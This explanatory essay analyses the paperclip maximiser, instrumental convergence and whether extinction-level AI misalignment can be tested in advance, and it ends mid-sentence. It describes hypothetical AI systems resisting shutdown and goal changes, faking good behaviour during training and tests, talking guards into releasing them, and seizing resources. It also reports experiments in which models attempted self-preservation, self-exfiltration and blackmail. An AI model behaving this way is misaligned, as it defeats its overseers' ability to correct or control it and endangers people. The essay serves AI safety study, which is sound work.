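# The paperclip maximiser, and whether extinction-level misalignment can be tested in advance

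## What it would mean to test for extinction in advance

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence (AI), far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described how such a machine would start turning the Earth into paperclip factories. Humanity would die as a side effect. People who work on AI safety use the example to show how a system could be catastrophic without malice or any fault in how it was built.

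Engineers mostly find out whether a machine is dangerous by running it and seeing what goes wrong, but this method fails for the paperclip maximiser. If its makers switch it on and nothing bad happens, they may have learned only that it has not acted yet. If it causes extinction, nobody will be left to record the result. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) argue in *Extinction Risks from AI* that unless people are already confident that AI will not cause extinction, they "should not test empirically" the hypothesis that it might. They add that less direct experiments have a milder form of the same problem, because these typically require building powerful AI, which increases the risk if there is one.

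It is harder to say how much anyone could learn beforehand, partly because people who argue about it mean different things by "test" and "learn".

### Intelligence, goals and misalignment

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that far exceeds human ability in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Pocket calculators and Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, don't qualify because their abilities are too narrow. He also excludes corporations and the scientific community. They can do things no individual could, but they are not unified intellects, and they do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

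A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. "Want" here describes what the agent's choices aim at and implies nothing about feelings. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but people do it because trouble with the authorities would interfere with other things they care about. People with very different ambitions therefore share the goal of filing their taxes. This illustrates instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

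Misalignment is a difference between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intend. Something similar happens when a call centre pays staff by the number of calls they finish, and some start hanging up on difficult callers, although the manager wanted callers' problems solved. Most misalignment is a nuisance. It is extinction-level when the system is able to kill all humans and its goals would lead it to do so. A tester can examine the ability and the goals separately. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly distinguishes capabilities, meaning what a system can do, from propensities, meaning how often and why it uses dangerous capabilities against its developers' preferences.

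The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A strong chess player can use her skill to beat an opponent or to lose convincingly to a young nephew, and losing convincingly may take more skill. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also considers the objection that a perfectly rational being would grasp moral truths and act on them, and answers that a system could be superb at planning while lacking whatever faculty is needed to do so. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how likely a particular laboratory is to build a system with a bad goal. But if the thesis is right, a high score on a test of competence gives no reassurance about the system's goals.

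### Verification and validation

Engineers already separate two kinds of checking, and a lift shows why. Suppose a building owner orders a lift with a car 1,100 mm wide and 1,400 mm deep, the minimum size in The Access Audit Handbook's *Passenger lifts*, a checklist for inspecting buildings. The doors must stay fully open for at least three seconds, a figure from the U.S. Access Board's *Chapter 4 Elevators and Platform Lifts*. The installer meets both requirements, and an inspector measures the car, times the doors and signs the form.

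Then a woman in a wheelchair rolls in forwards. The American guidance sets the turning space for a wheelchair at a circle 60 inches (about 1,520 mm) across, but she has only 1,100 mm, so at her floor she has to back out without a clear view behind her. If she needs more than three seconds, the doors close and the lift carries her off again. The American guidance also covers a device that reopens the doors, but the owner forgot to ask for one. Real standards have similar gaps. The British trade association LEIA points out that the accessibility standard for new lifts bases car sizes on wheelchairs, while mobility scooters are typically longer. The longest scooter in one sample measured 1,600 mm, and the commonly used car is 1,400 mm deep.

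The inspector carried out verification, which means checking that a system meets its written specification, but nobody did validation, the check that the specification and the system built to it deliver what people need. Teaching slides from UC Irvine, which take their definitions from a 1984 article by B. W. Boehm, summarise verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" Passing one check does not guarantee passing the other because, as IEEE's *System Verification And Validation* notes, people translate needs into requirements imperfectly.

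A paperclip maximiser would pass verification if its specification required only paperclips, but it would fail validation, which is harder to arrange. *SEH 5.0 Product Realization*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook, describes validation as testing the product under realistic or simulated conditions to see whether it suits its typical users. For the lift, this takes an afternoon and a volunteer with a wheelchair, and failure means a few rides to the wrong floor.

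### Four ways to learn about a dangerous system beforehand

Trying the finished product is one of several methods engineers use to check it. NASA lists test, demonstration, inspection and analysis, and generally uses analysis (calculation and modelling) when there is no product or prototype to try. For a dangerous AI system, it is more useful to sort the methods by what the investigator examines. She can run the system itself at full power, test weaker systems, test the system in a simulated or restricted setting, or reason from theory. Each method requires some assumption to apply its result to the real case.

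Running the system itself at full power requires the fewest assumptions about how closely the tested system resembles the one in question, because they are the same system. But it also requires that people can survive a failure. Some failures may fall short of extinction, such as a clumsy attempt that someone notices and stops, and people could learn a great deal from those. If the only possible failure is extinction, nobody will be alive to read any result except a pass. Even a pass covers only the period and circumstances of the run, so a month of good behaviour with no opportunity to misbehave doesn't show what the system would do if it had one.

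Testing weaker systems is less dangerous, but the results apply to stronger ones only if the feature under study persists as ability grows, or changes in a way that the investigator can predict. There is reason to doubt this, because a system's behaviour can reverse while its goal stays the same. If a paperclip maximiser can manage a factory but could not win a fight with its owners, its best plan for making paperclips is to do as they ask, because owners who distrust it will switch it off. Once it is able to win, its best plan may be to defy them. A weaker system may also fail to see the instrumental reasons that a stronger one would act on. Bostrom expects agents to recognise such reasons more reliably as they become more intelligent.

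Safeguards raise the same difficulty. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a hazard analysis method from systems engineering, describes operators who underestimate a system because new abilities have emerged or because it deliberately underperformed in tests, and who then use safeguards designed for a weaker one. NASA's general rule against this sort of inference, which was not written for AI, is that a product's good record in its original application is no substitute for checking it in a new one.

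A simulated or restricted setting allows an investigator to examine a strong system while limiting what it can affect. This includes examining a finished system's internals without letting it act, since the system exists and must still be confined. The restrictions have to hold, which is a large assumption for a superintelligence. Bostrom suggested that one running on an isolated computer, with only a text channel to the outside, might talk its handlers into releasing it. If the restrictions fail, the experiment becomes a full-power run. The system must also behave inside the setting as it would outside, and two recurring problems can undermine this. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was tested and those in which it is used, as when a driver who learned on empty roads first drives in rush hour. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it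 is being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that models can now often detect tests, which makes the results less trustworthy, and it calls for evaluations that models cannot distinguish from real use.

Theory is the only route that requires no dangerous system. Its conclusions carry over if its premises are true of the system eventually built. Bostrom offers three kinds of premise that could be used to predict a superintelligence's behaviour. The first is that its designers succeeded in giving it the goal they chose, in which case it will pursue that goal. The second is that they copied it from a human brain, in which case it may have kept some human motives. The third is that certain instrumental goals would serve nearly any final goal, so one can infer them while knowing almost nothing about the final goal itself. This last approach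 is the most ambitious because it requires the least information, but it still assumes an agent that plans and acts on its plans. Civil engineers trust a calculation about an unbuilt bridge because other people have tested many steel samples to breaking point. There is no comparable test data for superintelligence, so a theory of it has to rely on evidence from weaker or confined systems, along with the assumptions that evidence depends on.

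### Three claims that often run together

People arguing about testing tend to conflate three claims: that nobody can observe an extinction and learn from it, that nobody can detect misalignment beforehand, and that nobody can learn anything useful beforehand.

Obviously, nobody can learn from human extinction after it happens. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom concluded that trial and error is unworkable for such dangers and that people must anticipate them and pay for prevention in advance. Humanity's survival so far is also poor evidence that the risk is low. As the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page explains, anyone who looks back will count zero past extinctions of their own kind, whether the chance was high or low. But these arguments only concern what we can learn from hindsight. They apply equally to asteroids, and astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit years before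 it arrives.

Unlike an asteroid, an AI system might change its behaviour because it is being observed, and this is the main ground for saying that nobody can detect misalignment beforehand. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes in its review of threat models a 2022 argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that a model could fake good behaviour during training to win trust and secure its deployment, then seize power.

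Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Let *m* be the probability, before any test, that a system is misaligned, and let *c* be the probability that a misaligned system passes the test. Suppose that aligned systems always pass. After a pass, the probability of misalignment is

*mc* / (*mc* + 1 − *m*).

With *m* at 10%, a test that catches nine misaligned systems in ten (*c* = 0.1) lowers the figure to about 1.1%. A test that catches half lowers it to about 5.3%. If every misaligned system passes (*c* = 1), the figure stays at 10%. The strict form of the claim that detection is impossible is that *c* equals 1 for every test that anyone could devise.

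This looks too strong for existing systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that models in controlled experiments, under specific circumstances, have attempted self-preservation, tried to copy themselves out of their developers' control, and resorted to blackmail. These are possible early warnings, and testers did see them. A pessimist can reply that these were the systems that failed to hide such behaviour, and that *c* may rise towards 1 as systems get better at recognising tests. That reply is hard to settle by counting cases, because measuring *c* for superintelligences would require a collection of superintelligences already known to be misaligned.

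Even if no test could reveal a system's goals, tests could reveal whether it can write its own attack software, or how quickly human operators notice when something goes wrong. The impossibility of detection therefore does not imply the stronger claim that nobody can learn anything useful beforehand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that extinction cannot be the endpoint of a controlled experiment and proposes studying narrower quantities, each with a stated set of tasks, a deployment configuration, an observation period and a criterion of success. Such measurements can constrain parts of a larger model, provided researchers state the assumptions behind the extrapolation.

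Kovarik and colleagues are more doubtful. They raise the possibility that extinction by AI is "invisible to current scientific methods", because a theoretical model rich enough to be informative may be too complex to analyse, and experiments may require ever more powerful AI. They allow that the question might still be split into independent sub-problems that researchers could study separately.

Multiplying the chances that two safeguards fail gives the chance that both fail only if the failures are independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates control before and during a catastrophe from recovery afterwards, and warns that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both. Suppose researchers estimate a 10% chance that control fails and a 10% chance that recovery then fails, but they studied recovery with everything else in working order. Multiplying gives a 1% chance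 that both fail. If both depend on one power grid, and control fails because the grid collapses, the true figure could be close to 10%.

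## The paperclip maximiser: the thought experiment of 2003

The paperclip maximiser takes up about three sentences of the paper that people usually cite for it. Bostrom uses it to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence might want only to serve humanity, he writes, or it might have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change it. Later he considers how people could fail to give a superintelligence philanthropic goals. Its creators might build it to serve only themselves, or well-meaning programmers might make a big mistake in designing its goals and end up with the paperclip maximiser, whose factories spread from the Earth into space.

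Bostrom's paper lacks several details that people now associate with the story. It has no factory owner, and nobody orders any paperclips. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 book chapter about Bostrom, instead describes a system tasked with improving a paperclip factory's output. Bostrom doesn't describe anyone dying either, although it is hard to see how people would live on a planet made of factories. He concluded that superintelligence should be built as soon as possible, with great care, because he thought it would probably arrive sooner or later and could help with other dangers, such as nanotechnology in war.

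### Who thought of it first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentioned paperclips in public a few months before Bostrom did. On 11 March 2003 he wrote to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in future technology, about hostile AIs that had only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". The date is consistent with the list's archive, where his message is number 4140 and number 4124, a physics note by Finney (2003), was sent on 10 March.

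Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden held from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and it appeared on his homepage between 29 July and 5 August. But he must have written it before the conference, possibly before March. He and Yudkowsky also knew each other's work. They were already arguing on the Extropians list in 1999 (Yudkowsky, *Re: Posthuman mind control*, 1999), and Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on two other subjects but credits nobody for the paperclips. Either could have picked up the example from the other in conversation. Yudkowsky told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018 that, as far as he knew, the example was his, and in 2023 he offered $200 for an older message that he remembered writing. Nobody seems to have found it, and it remains unclear who thought of the example first.

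The general idea may be older than both. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* reports, without giving a date, that Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, "once suggested" a similar case. In it, a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, might take over all of the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The wiki article *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, by Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, gives a version in which the system converts all available matter into the most efficient possible computer processors.

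Minsky's program would manufacture objects only as a means to a proof, and its job would end once it had one correct proof. This kind of story therefore needs neither a physical product nor an endless goal. The paperclip version has both, which makes its reasoning easier to follow.

### The steps and their premises

The story begins with a goal that has no upper limit. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines the agent as one that takes whichever action it believes will lead to the greatest number of paperclips. More exactly, it scores an outcome by how many paperclips there are and how long each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe:

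*U* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of paperclips that ever exist, and each *t* is the number of seconds that one of them lasts. The ten-billionth paperclip adds as much as the first if it lasts as long.

Suppose the agent can either run one factory and make a billion paperclips, or try to turn all the iron in the Earth into paperclips. Iron is about a third of the planet's mass, enough for roughly 2 × 10²⁷ paperclips at a gram each. Even if the larger plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of working and otherwise yields nothing, its expected output is 2 × 10¹⁸ paperclips, two billion times the factory's. An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips will choose the larger plan, since the harm to everyone else does not lower its score.

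The maximiser must also plan well, though for the thought experiment it doesn't matter how it gets that ability. A machine with the same goal and no foresight would just bend wire until the wire ran out. Multicore and colleagues describe an agent that improves its own intelligence because a more intelligent agent can make more paperclips, and repeats this until it is far beyond human level. But they add that a less capable system might take over an already heavily automated society with a relatively narrow trick. Yudkowsky also came to put less weight on self-improvement. In an interview transcribed in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), he points to AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games without redesigning itself.

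Humans could also interfere by switching the machine off or changing its goal, and either would mean fewer paperclips. According to Harris, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson wasn't worried, because he could unplug the machine or shoot it. Yudkowsky replied that Tyson should imagine himself as the one in the box, with a less intelligent being outside holding the gun. In that position, Tyson would try to seem friendly rather than start by demanding money and an internet connection. A paperclip maximiser that understood people would do the same, because people give more resources to a machine they believe is nice.

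So the story works only if people can hinder the AI but can't defeat it. Yudkowsky's evidence that people are this weak includes two role-playing games by text chat, in which he played an AI confined to a computer and the other person played a guard who could release it. Both guards had been confident that they would keep it in, and both afterwards confirmed by signed email that they had let it out. Bostrom cited the first results as preliminary experimental evidence. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can check what persuaded the guards. Two games between humans also give little idea of how often a real guard would give in, though they do show that a guard's confidence is less reliable than it seems.

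Finally, humans and their surroundings are usable matter. In a list of premises to which the economist Caplan (2016) responded, Yudkowsky wrote that a paperclip maximiser doesn't hate anyone, but people are made of atoms it could use, so leaving them alive means giving up paperclips it could have made. If we take the example literally, the machine would gain little from human bodies, since each contains about four grams of iron, enough for four paperclips. The ground under people's farms contains far more, and a machine that strip-mined it could starve everyone.

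This last premise depends on the first. A machine built to make a few tonnes of paperclips could buy the wire and would have no use for anyone's farm. A machine with an unlimited goal would eventually have a use for every deposit of iron, however small or inconvenient. Mining asteroids would do little to protect the Earth, because the machine would use both.

### Why paperclips?

The goal is deliberately dull. Multicore and colleagues explain that paperclips carry little emotional weight and that nobody is likely to build such a machine. A goal such as winning wars already sounds dangerous, and readers could blame the disaster on the AI's army. A worthy goal would distract people into discussing its merits, though the thought experiment applies to worthy goals too. An AI built to eliminate cancer could succeed by vaporising all humans, and one that maximised smiles as a measure of happiness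 might reconfigure people's faces or fill the galaxy with tiny smiling ones.

The example's silliness is a drawback because people who hear about paperclips tend to picture an office supplier with a careless manager, which affects the lesson they draw.

### A bad order, or a goal nobody chose?

The story has two versions, which differ over where the AI's goal came from. In the familiar version, somebody tells the AI to make paperclips and forgets to set a limit. The AI pursues exactly the goal it was given, and the mistake lies in that goal. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment. In the other version, the developers try to train the AI towards a sensible goal, but it ends up with a different one, such as making paperclips, that looks arbitrary to them. This is a failure of inner alignment.

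Multicore and colleagues report that Yudkowsky has since said he meant the goal to be accidental. In a 2018 tweet he described a superintelligence whose utility function, the rule by which it ranks outcomes, seems random to humans. The things that score highest per gram happen to be tiny molecular structures shaped like paperclips, which would not hold paper together. The newer name, "squiggle maximiser", is less likely to suggest a paperclip factory.

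The early messages don't make clear what Yudkowsky had in mind. In March 2003 he mentioned paperclips only in passing. In *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he remarked that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course". That sounds more like a deliberate design than an accident of training, although it was a joking aside and he may not have been thinking about the difference. Bostrom's version fits the "bad order" reading slightly better, because his programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system. But he doesn't describe the mistake, and it could be the choice of a poor training method.

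In the Harris interview, Yudkowsky uses an analogy with evolution to explain how training could produce a goal that nobody chose. Developers train modern AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to improve its score on some measure. Natural selection worked in roughly the same way, and its measure was how many copies of its genes an organism spread. It eventually produced humans, who are generally intelligent and mostly don't care about spreading their genes. They care about hundreds of other things, many of which used to help with reproduction. Yudkowsky expects any current method of producing general intelligence to have the same result.

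The analogy shows that a process can select hard for one thing and produce a mind that wants other things. Because it rests on a single case, it doesn't show how often this happens. Human developers can also at least try to inspect an AI, notice an unwanted motive and change the training, which natural selection could not do. This may not help much if they can't recognise the motive when they look.

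The origin of the AI's goal affects how testers could find the fault. If somebody gave the AI a bad order, the fault is in the written instructions before anyone switches the machine on, and a careful reader might notice that "as many as possible" has no limit. A later section treats the order as a software requirement and examines what such a reader could catch. But if training produced the goal, the written instructions may be faultless, and an investigator would have to find the problem in the trained system's behaviour or internals. A project could also have both faults, and correcting the order would then leave the accidental goal in place.

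### Would a limit help?

An obvious fix is to ask for fewer paperclips. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make at least one million. After making a million, the AI would still have a reason to continue if it had nothing to lose by doing so, because it could never be completely certain that it had succeeded. Its sensors could be faulty, or it could have miscounted.

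Some illustrative numbers make the reasoning clearer. Let the outcome be worth 1 if there are at least a million paperclips and 0 if there are not. The expected value of a plan is then simply the probability that it succeeds. After finishing production, the AI is 99.9999% sure that it has enough, which leaves a one-in-a-million chance of a shortfall. Suppose that a recount would detect nine shortfalls in ten, and that the AI would then make the missing paperclips. Its probability of success would rise to 99.99999%, a gain of

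0.9999999 − 0.999999 = 0.0000009.

The gain comes from the chance to correct a shortfall, since counting alone doesn't add any paperclips. It is tiny, but an AI that loses nothing by recounting does better to recount. Another recount of the same quality would gain 0.00000009, and the one after that a tenth of that amount. The gains never reach zero, so such an AI never has a reason to stop.

Now suppose that each recount carries a penalty of 0.0000001 on the same scale. The first is still worthwhile, but the second would gain slightly less than the penalty, so the AI stops after one. If the penalty is 0.000001, it doesn't recount at all. All the further precautions it could take, including turning the Earth into counting machines, could together gain no more than 0.000001, because that is all the doubt it has left, so a very small penalty would be enough to prevent the disaster.

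This is encouraging, but I would be wrong to leave out two difficulties.

Under the goal as stated, electricity, land and human lives affect the score only if they change the chance of reaching a million paperclips. Someone has to add penalties for using or harming them, and choose the right ones, because a penalty for using electricity would not protect farmland.

The calculation also begins after production has finished, when there is hardly any doubt left to remove, but there may be much more earlier on. If the AI thinks there is a 5% chance that people will switch it off before it reaches a million paperclips, preventing this is worth up to 0.05, which is 50,000 times the penalty that was enough to stop the recounts. Accepting a lower standard of certainty, say 95%, removes the reason to recount, but it permits any plan that reaches 95%, including a ruinous one.

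Yudkowsky makes a similar point with an even smaller number. He imagines asking an AI to put two strawberries, identical at the cellular level, on a plate. This would require new biotechnology, so the AI would have to be very capable. It could improve its chances by preventing its own shutdown or building giant fortresses around the strawberries. He guesses that getting the strawberries without destroying the world is at least 90% of the whole alignment problem. He doesn't derive that figure, but the example shows that extreme measures can help an AI fulfil even a modest request.

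### Could something so intelligent want something so stupid?

A paperclip maximiser's goal is to make paperclips, not to keep documents together, so how useful paperclips are doesn't matter to it. Many people's first reaction, though, is that a superintelligence would see how pointless paperclips are. In 2004 Keith Henson, a member of another mailing list, suggested that if the machine thought about what paperclips are used for, it might switch from metal to plastic, then to report covers, which do a better job, and finally to magnetic media. Yudkowsky replied by asking why any of this would matter to a mind whose only goal is paperclips.

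*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* makes a related objection, using an AI meant to make people happy. If a person proposed making everyone happy by forcibly rewiring their brains to enjoy sitting in a bottle of dopamine, most of us would think that person insane. It seems odd to call the same proposal superintelligent when it comes from a machine. The objection has some force if the machine is trying to do what its makers meant, because then it has badly misunderstood them, but less if it understands them perfectly well and is pursuing something else.

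Defenders of the orthogonality thesis reply that a goal's silliness is a fault only relative to some other goal. Yudkowsky asks Harris to imagine a powerful being that offers our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip we make. We would become very good at making paperclips, and we would keep growing food, doing research and defending ourselves because we couldn't make them otherwise. Yudkowsky claims that a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be just as effective as a civilisation paid to make them.

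One might object that the civilisation is sensible only because it wants the money. Yudkowsky answers by describing the machine in terms of two factual questions, which are how many paperclips a given policy would lead to and which policy would lead to the most. A system that keeps working out the answer to the second question and acting on it is a paperclip maximiser. It could know everything about what is good and still make paperclips, because nothing connects that knowledge to its actions.

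Yudkowsky does not claim that all minds work like this. He says humans may change their values as they become more intelligent, and other agents could too. He and Bostrom had argued about a similar question in 1999. Bostrom held that people's fundamental values can change, as they may at puberty, but not through a rational choice. Yudkowsky asked whether someone raised as a New Age believer who becomes an agnostic isn't choosing rationally. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with either answer, because it only requires that some highly intelligent agents would keep their goals.

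Another way to resist the argument is to define intelligence so that it includes good values. The paperclip maximiser would then not count as intelligent, but it would still turn the planet into factories. Some sceptics accept that a capable AI need not have good values. Yudkowsky had challenged Caplan to say which premises he denied. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the orthogonality premise too full of jargon to judge.

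The thought experiment shows that great intelligence and a worthless goal can coherently be combined. This casts doubt on the claim that any sufficiently intelligent system must be benign, since a single possible exception would disprove it. The thought experiment cannot establish that anyone is likely to build such a system, because that depends on how developers make their systems and what goals tend to result.

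The physicist David Deutsch seems to have had likelihood in mind. According to MIRI's transcript, Harris understood him to accept that people could build a system that destroyed them, but to think they would have to be so stupid to do it that they almost certainly won't. The paperclip thought experiment doesn't show how likely people are to build such a system. Bostrom's argument that simple goals would be easier to give an AI than humanlike ones does bear on likelihood, but it is most convincing if programmers write the goal by hand. Developers train today's language models on large amounts of human writing, and it is much less clear which goals are easy to produce that way.

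Yudkowsky told Harris that he thinks alignment is possible, and that with a textbook from sixty years in the future it might not even be very complicated. But he fears that a careless version of a powerful AI could be ready two years before a safe one. The size of the gap, if there is one, depends on engineering that nobody had done when he said this.

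## A small formal model of instrumental convergence

The thesis of instrumental convergence is a claim about what most goals have in common. If it is true, a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could cause much the same trouble as a paperclip maximiser. The paperclip story cannot establish the thesis because it describes only one imagined machine, but in a small enough model anyone can check the thesis by counting.

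### Five goals on the way to paperclips

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His examples include protecting oneself from harm, improving oneself, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Bostrom took up the idea in 2012 but avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a human-like inner urge. He listed five goals and noted exceptions.

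The first is self-preservation, which is the paperclip machine's reason for not letting people switch it off. The machine wouldn't need to preserve any particular body, though. If an exact copy were ready to take over the factory, scrapping the original wouldn't reduce paperclip production.

The machine also has a reason to stop people changing its final goal. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity, and he considers it more fundamental than survival for software that can copy itself. An agent might still change its own goals if others could inspect them. For example, if a steel supplier refused to deal with the machine until keeping promises was one of its final goals, the machine might adopt that goal to get the steel.

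Cognitive enhancement would help the agent plan, and better technology would let it make more paperclips from each tonne of metal. Both take resources, and an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

The last goal is resource acquisition. Bostrom expects resources in space to become very easy to acquire once a machine can build self-copying probes, because a single successful launch could start the colonisation of a large part of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to defend it. But a late starter might gain nothing if rivals of similar power had already claimed that material.

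Because these things would help with a wide range of final goals, Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. But showing that something would help an agent doesn't establish that the agent will pursue it, and much of the later argument is about how to get from the first claim to the second.

### One way to be off and *k* ways to stay on

In this model, an agent chooses once, now, between entering a permanent "off" state and staying on, which lets it settle later into one of *k* other permanent states. It cares only about its final state, because anything that happens before then is negligible compared with an endless future. We don't know its goal, so we treat the value it places on each of the *k* + 1 permanent states as an independent random draw from the same continuous distribution.

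The agent does best to stay on unless "off" has the highest value of all. Ties have zero probability, because the distribution is continuous. Since every value comes from the same distribution, no state has a better chance than any other of coming top. "Off" therefore comes top with probability 1/(*k* + 1), and the probability that staying on is optimal is

1 − 1/(*k* + 1) = *k*/(*k* + 1).

The case *k* = 2 is easy to check by hand. Call the two other states A and B. There are six possible rankings, from best to worst:

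- off, A, B
- off, B, A
- A, off, B
- A, B, off
- B, off, A
- B, A, off

"Off" ranks first in two of the six possible orderings, so staying on is optimal in the other four, or two-thirds. If staying on gives a choice of three states, the share is 75%, and with 99 states it is 99%.

Staying on is usually better because the best of several draws usually beats a single draw. This doesn't depend on a survival instinct or the shape of the distribution, but it does depend on the assumption about the long run. An agent that cared only about the next moment would compare "off" with whatever state came next, and would be equally likely to prefer either, however large *k* was.

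### What "most goals" means in the theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove results of this kind for a much larger class of environments, called Markov decision processes. Such a process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Their main result on shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over an endless run, so only the long run counts, as in the small model.

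In this model, the power of a state is roughly how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions. If values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can reach either of two permanent states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With three permanent states, the power is 3/4. Power in this sense is the ability to reach outcomes one might want, and it doesn't have to involve control over anyone.

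The theorems don't require random goals, so they are more general than the small model, but their use of "most" is easy to misread. For example, a reward function might give 10 to "off" and 3, 2 and 1 to states A, B and C. The same four numbers can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and Turner and colleagues call the collection of all 24 reward functions an orbit. "Off" receives the 10 in six of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18. The count would be the same for any four different numbers.

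Turner and colleagues say a statement holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions satisfy it as satisfy the reverse. This is weaker than the usual meaning of "most", since a tie is enough. The 75% in the example comes from counting that particular orbit. They suspect that more complex environments produce stronger incentives to seek power, but leave showing this to future work.

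The vote depends on a symmetry. Swapping the rewards of "off" and A turns every assignment in which "off" is best into one in which A is best. Each vote for "off" is therefore cancelled by a vote for staying on, while the votes from assignments that favour B or C remain. For the argument to work in general, the set of long-run outcomes the agent can reach by one action must contain a copy of the set it can reach by the other, made by swapping states in this way. Shutdown fits this requirement well because it is usually a single state with no exit, and a single state is easy to copy.

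Turner and colleagues use an example from the video game Pac-Man. In one position, a ghost kills the player if the player moves left, while other moves leave thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward will avoid dying there, even though most of those functions are nothing like the game's real score.

In other environments, irregular randomness can prevent two sets of outcomes from matching. The version of the theorem that covers both short-sighted and patient agents also needs symmetries that Turner and colleagues describe as hard to satisfy. They assume that the environment is finite and fully observable, and that the agent acts optimally. They expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal.

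An action that leads to more power can also be less likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which develops the same mathematics, describes an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, against 2/3 for the second. As an analogy, suppose that one road junction leads to three towns and a nearer one leads to two of them. A driver who is equally likely to be heading for any of the three keeps more towns within reach by going to the first junction, but two times in three the nearer junction is the quicker way.

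### Taking resources from a place the agent ignores

The "off" model contains no resources such as steel, sunlight or farmland. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) include resources in a model that divides the universe into regions. The agent's total score is the sum of its scores for the regions, and resources gained in one region can be used in another. They then ask whether the agent would leave a region alone if the region's condition made no difference to its score.

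Suppose a paperclip agent can make at most 1,000 tonnes of paperclips without touching the region where people live. It could also mine that region, replacing any resources the mining uses up, and the extra metal would raise the total to 1,100 tonnes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then includes at least one action that extracts resources from the region. This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region. If the region's condition can change the agent's score by at most the equivalent of 80 tonnes, mining is still worthwhile because it adds 100. If the condition can change the score by as much as 150 tonnes, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will mine, and the outcome depends on how much damage mining does.

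The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that readers who already accept Omohundro's argument will find them trivial. But the proofs show exactly what would have to be true for the agent to leave people alone. However much energy there is in space, the agent would have to use up more resources in taking the Earth's than it gained from them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is unlikely, because sunlight alone delivers roughly ten million joules a day to each square metre of land. The agent would trade with people only while trade brought in more than taking things by force, so profitable trade would not be enough to protect them.

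However, "extracts resources" in this model could mean something as mild as putting up a solar panel in a desert. The theorem shows that the agent will act in the region, not that it will make the region uninhabitable. For the stronger conclusion, Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely partly on a toy universe made of bits, in which the agent wants as many 1s as possible and can permanently burn a bit for the energy to change another. When the agent is indifferent to a region and there are enough 0s elsewhere to change, it burns every bit in that region or all but one. This result follows from rules that make almost every bit worth burning. The general model also gives the agent perfect knowledge and places it outside the environment, so the model has no natural way to represent the agent's destruction.

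### Goals that nobody drew from a hat

The figure of *k*/(*k* + 1) depends on treating "off" like every other state. Suppose instead that developers manage, 95% of the time, to produce an agent that values "off" above everything else, and that in the remaining 5% its values are random as before. Staying on is then optimal with probability

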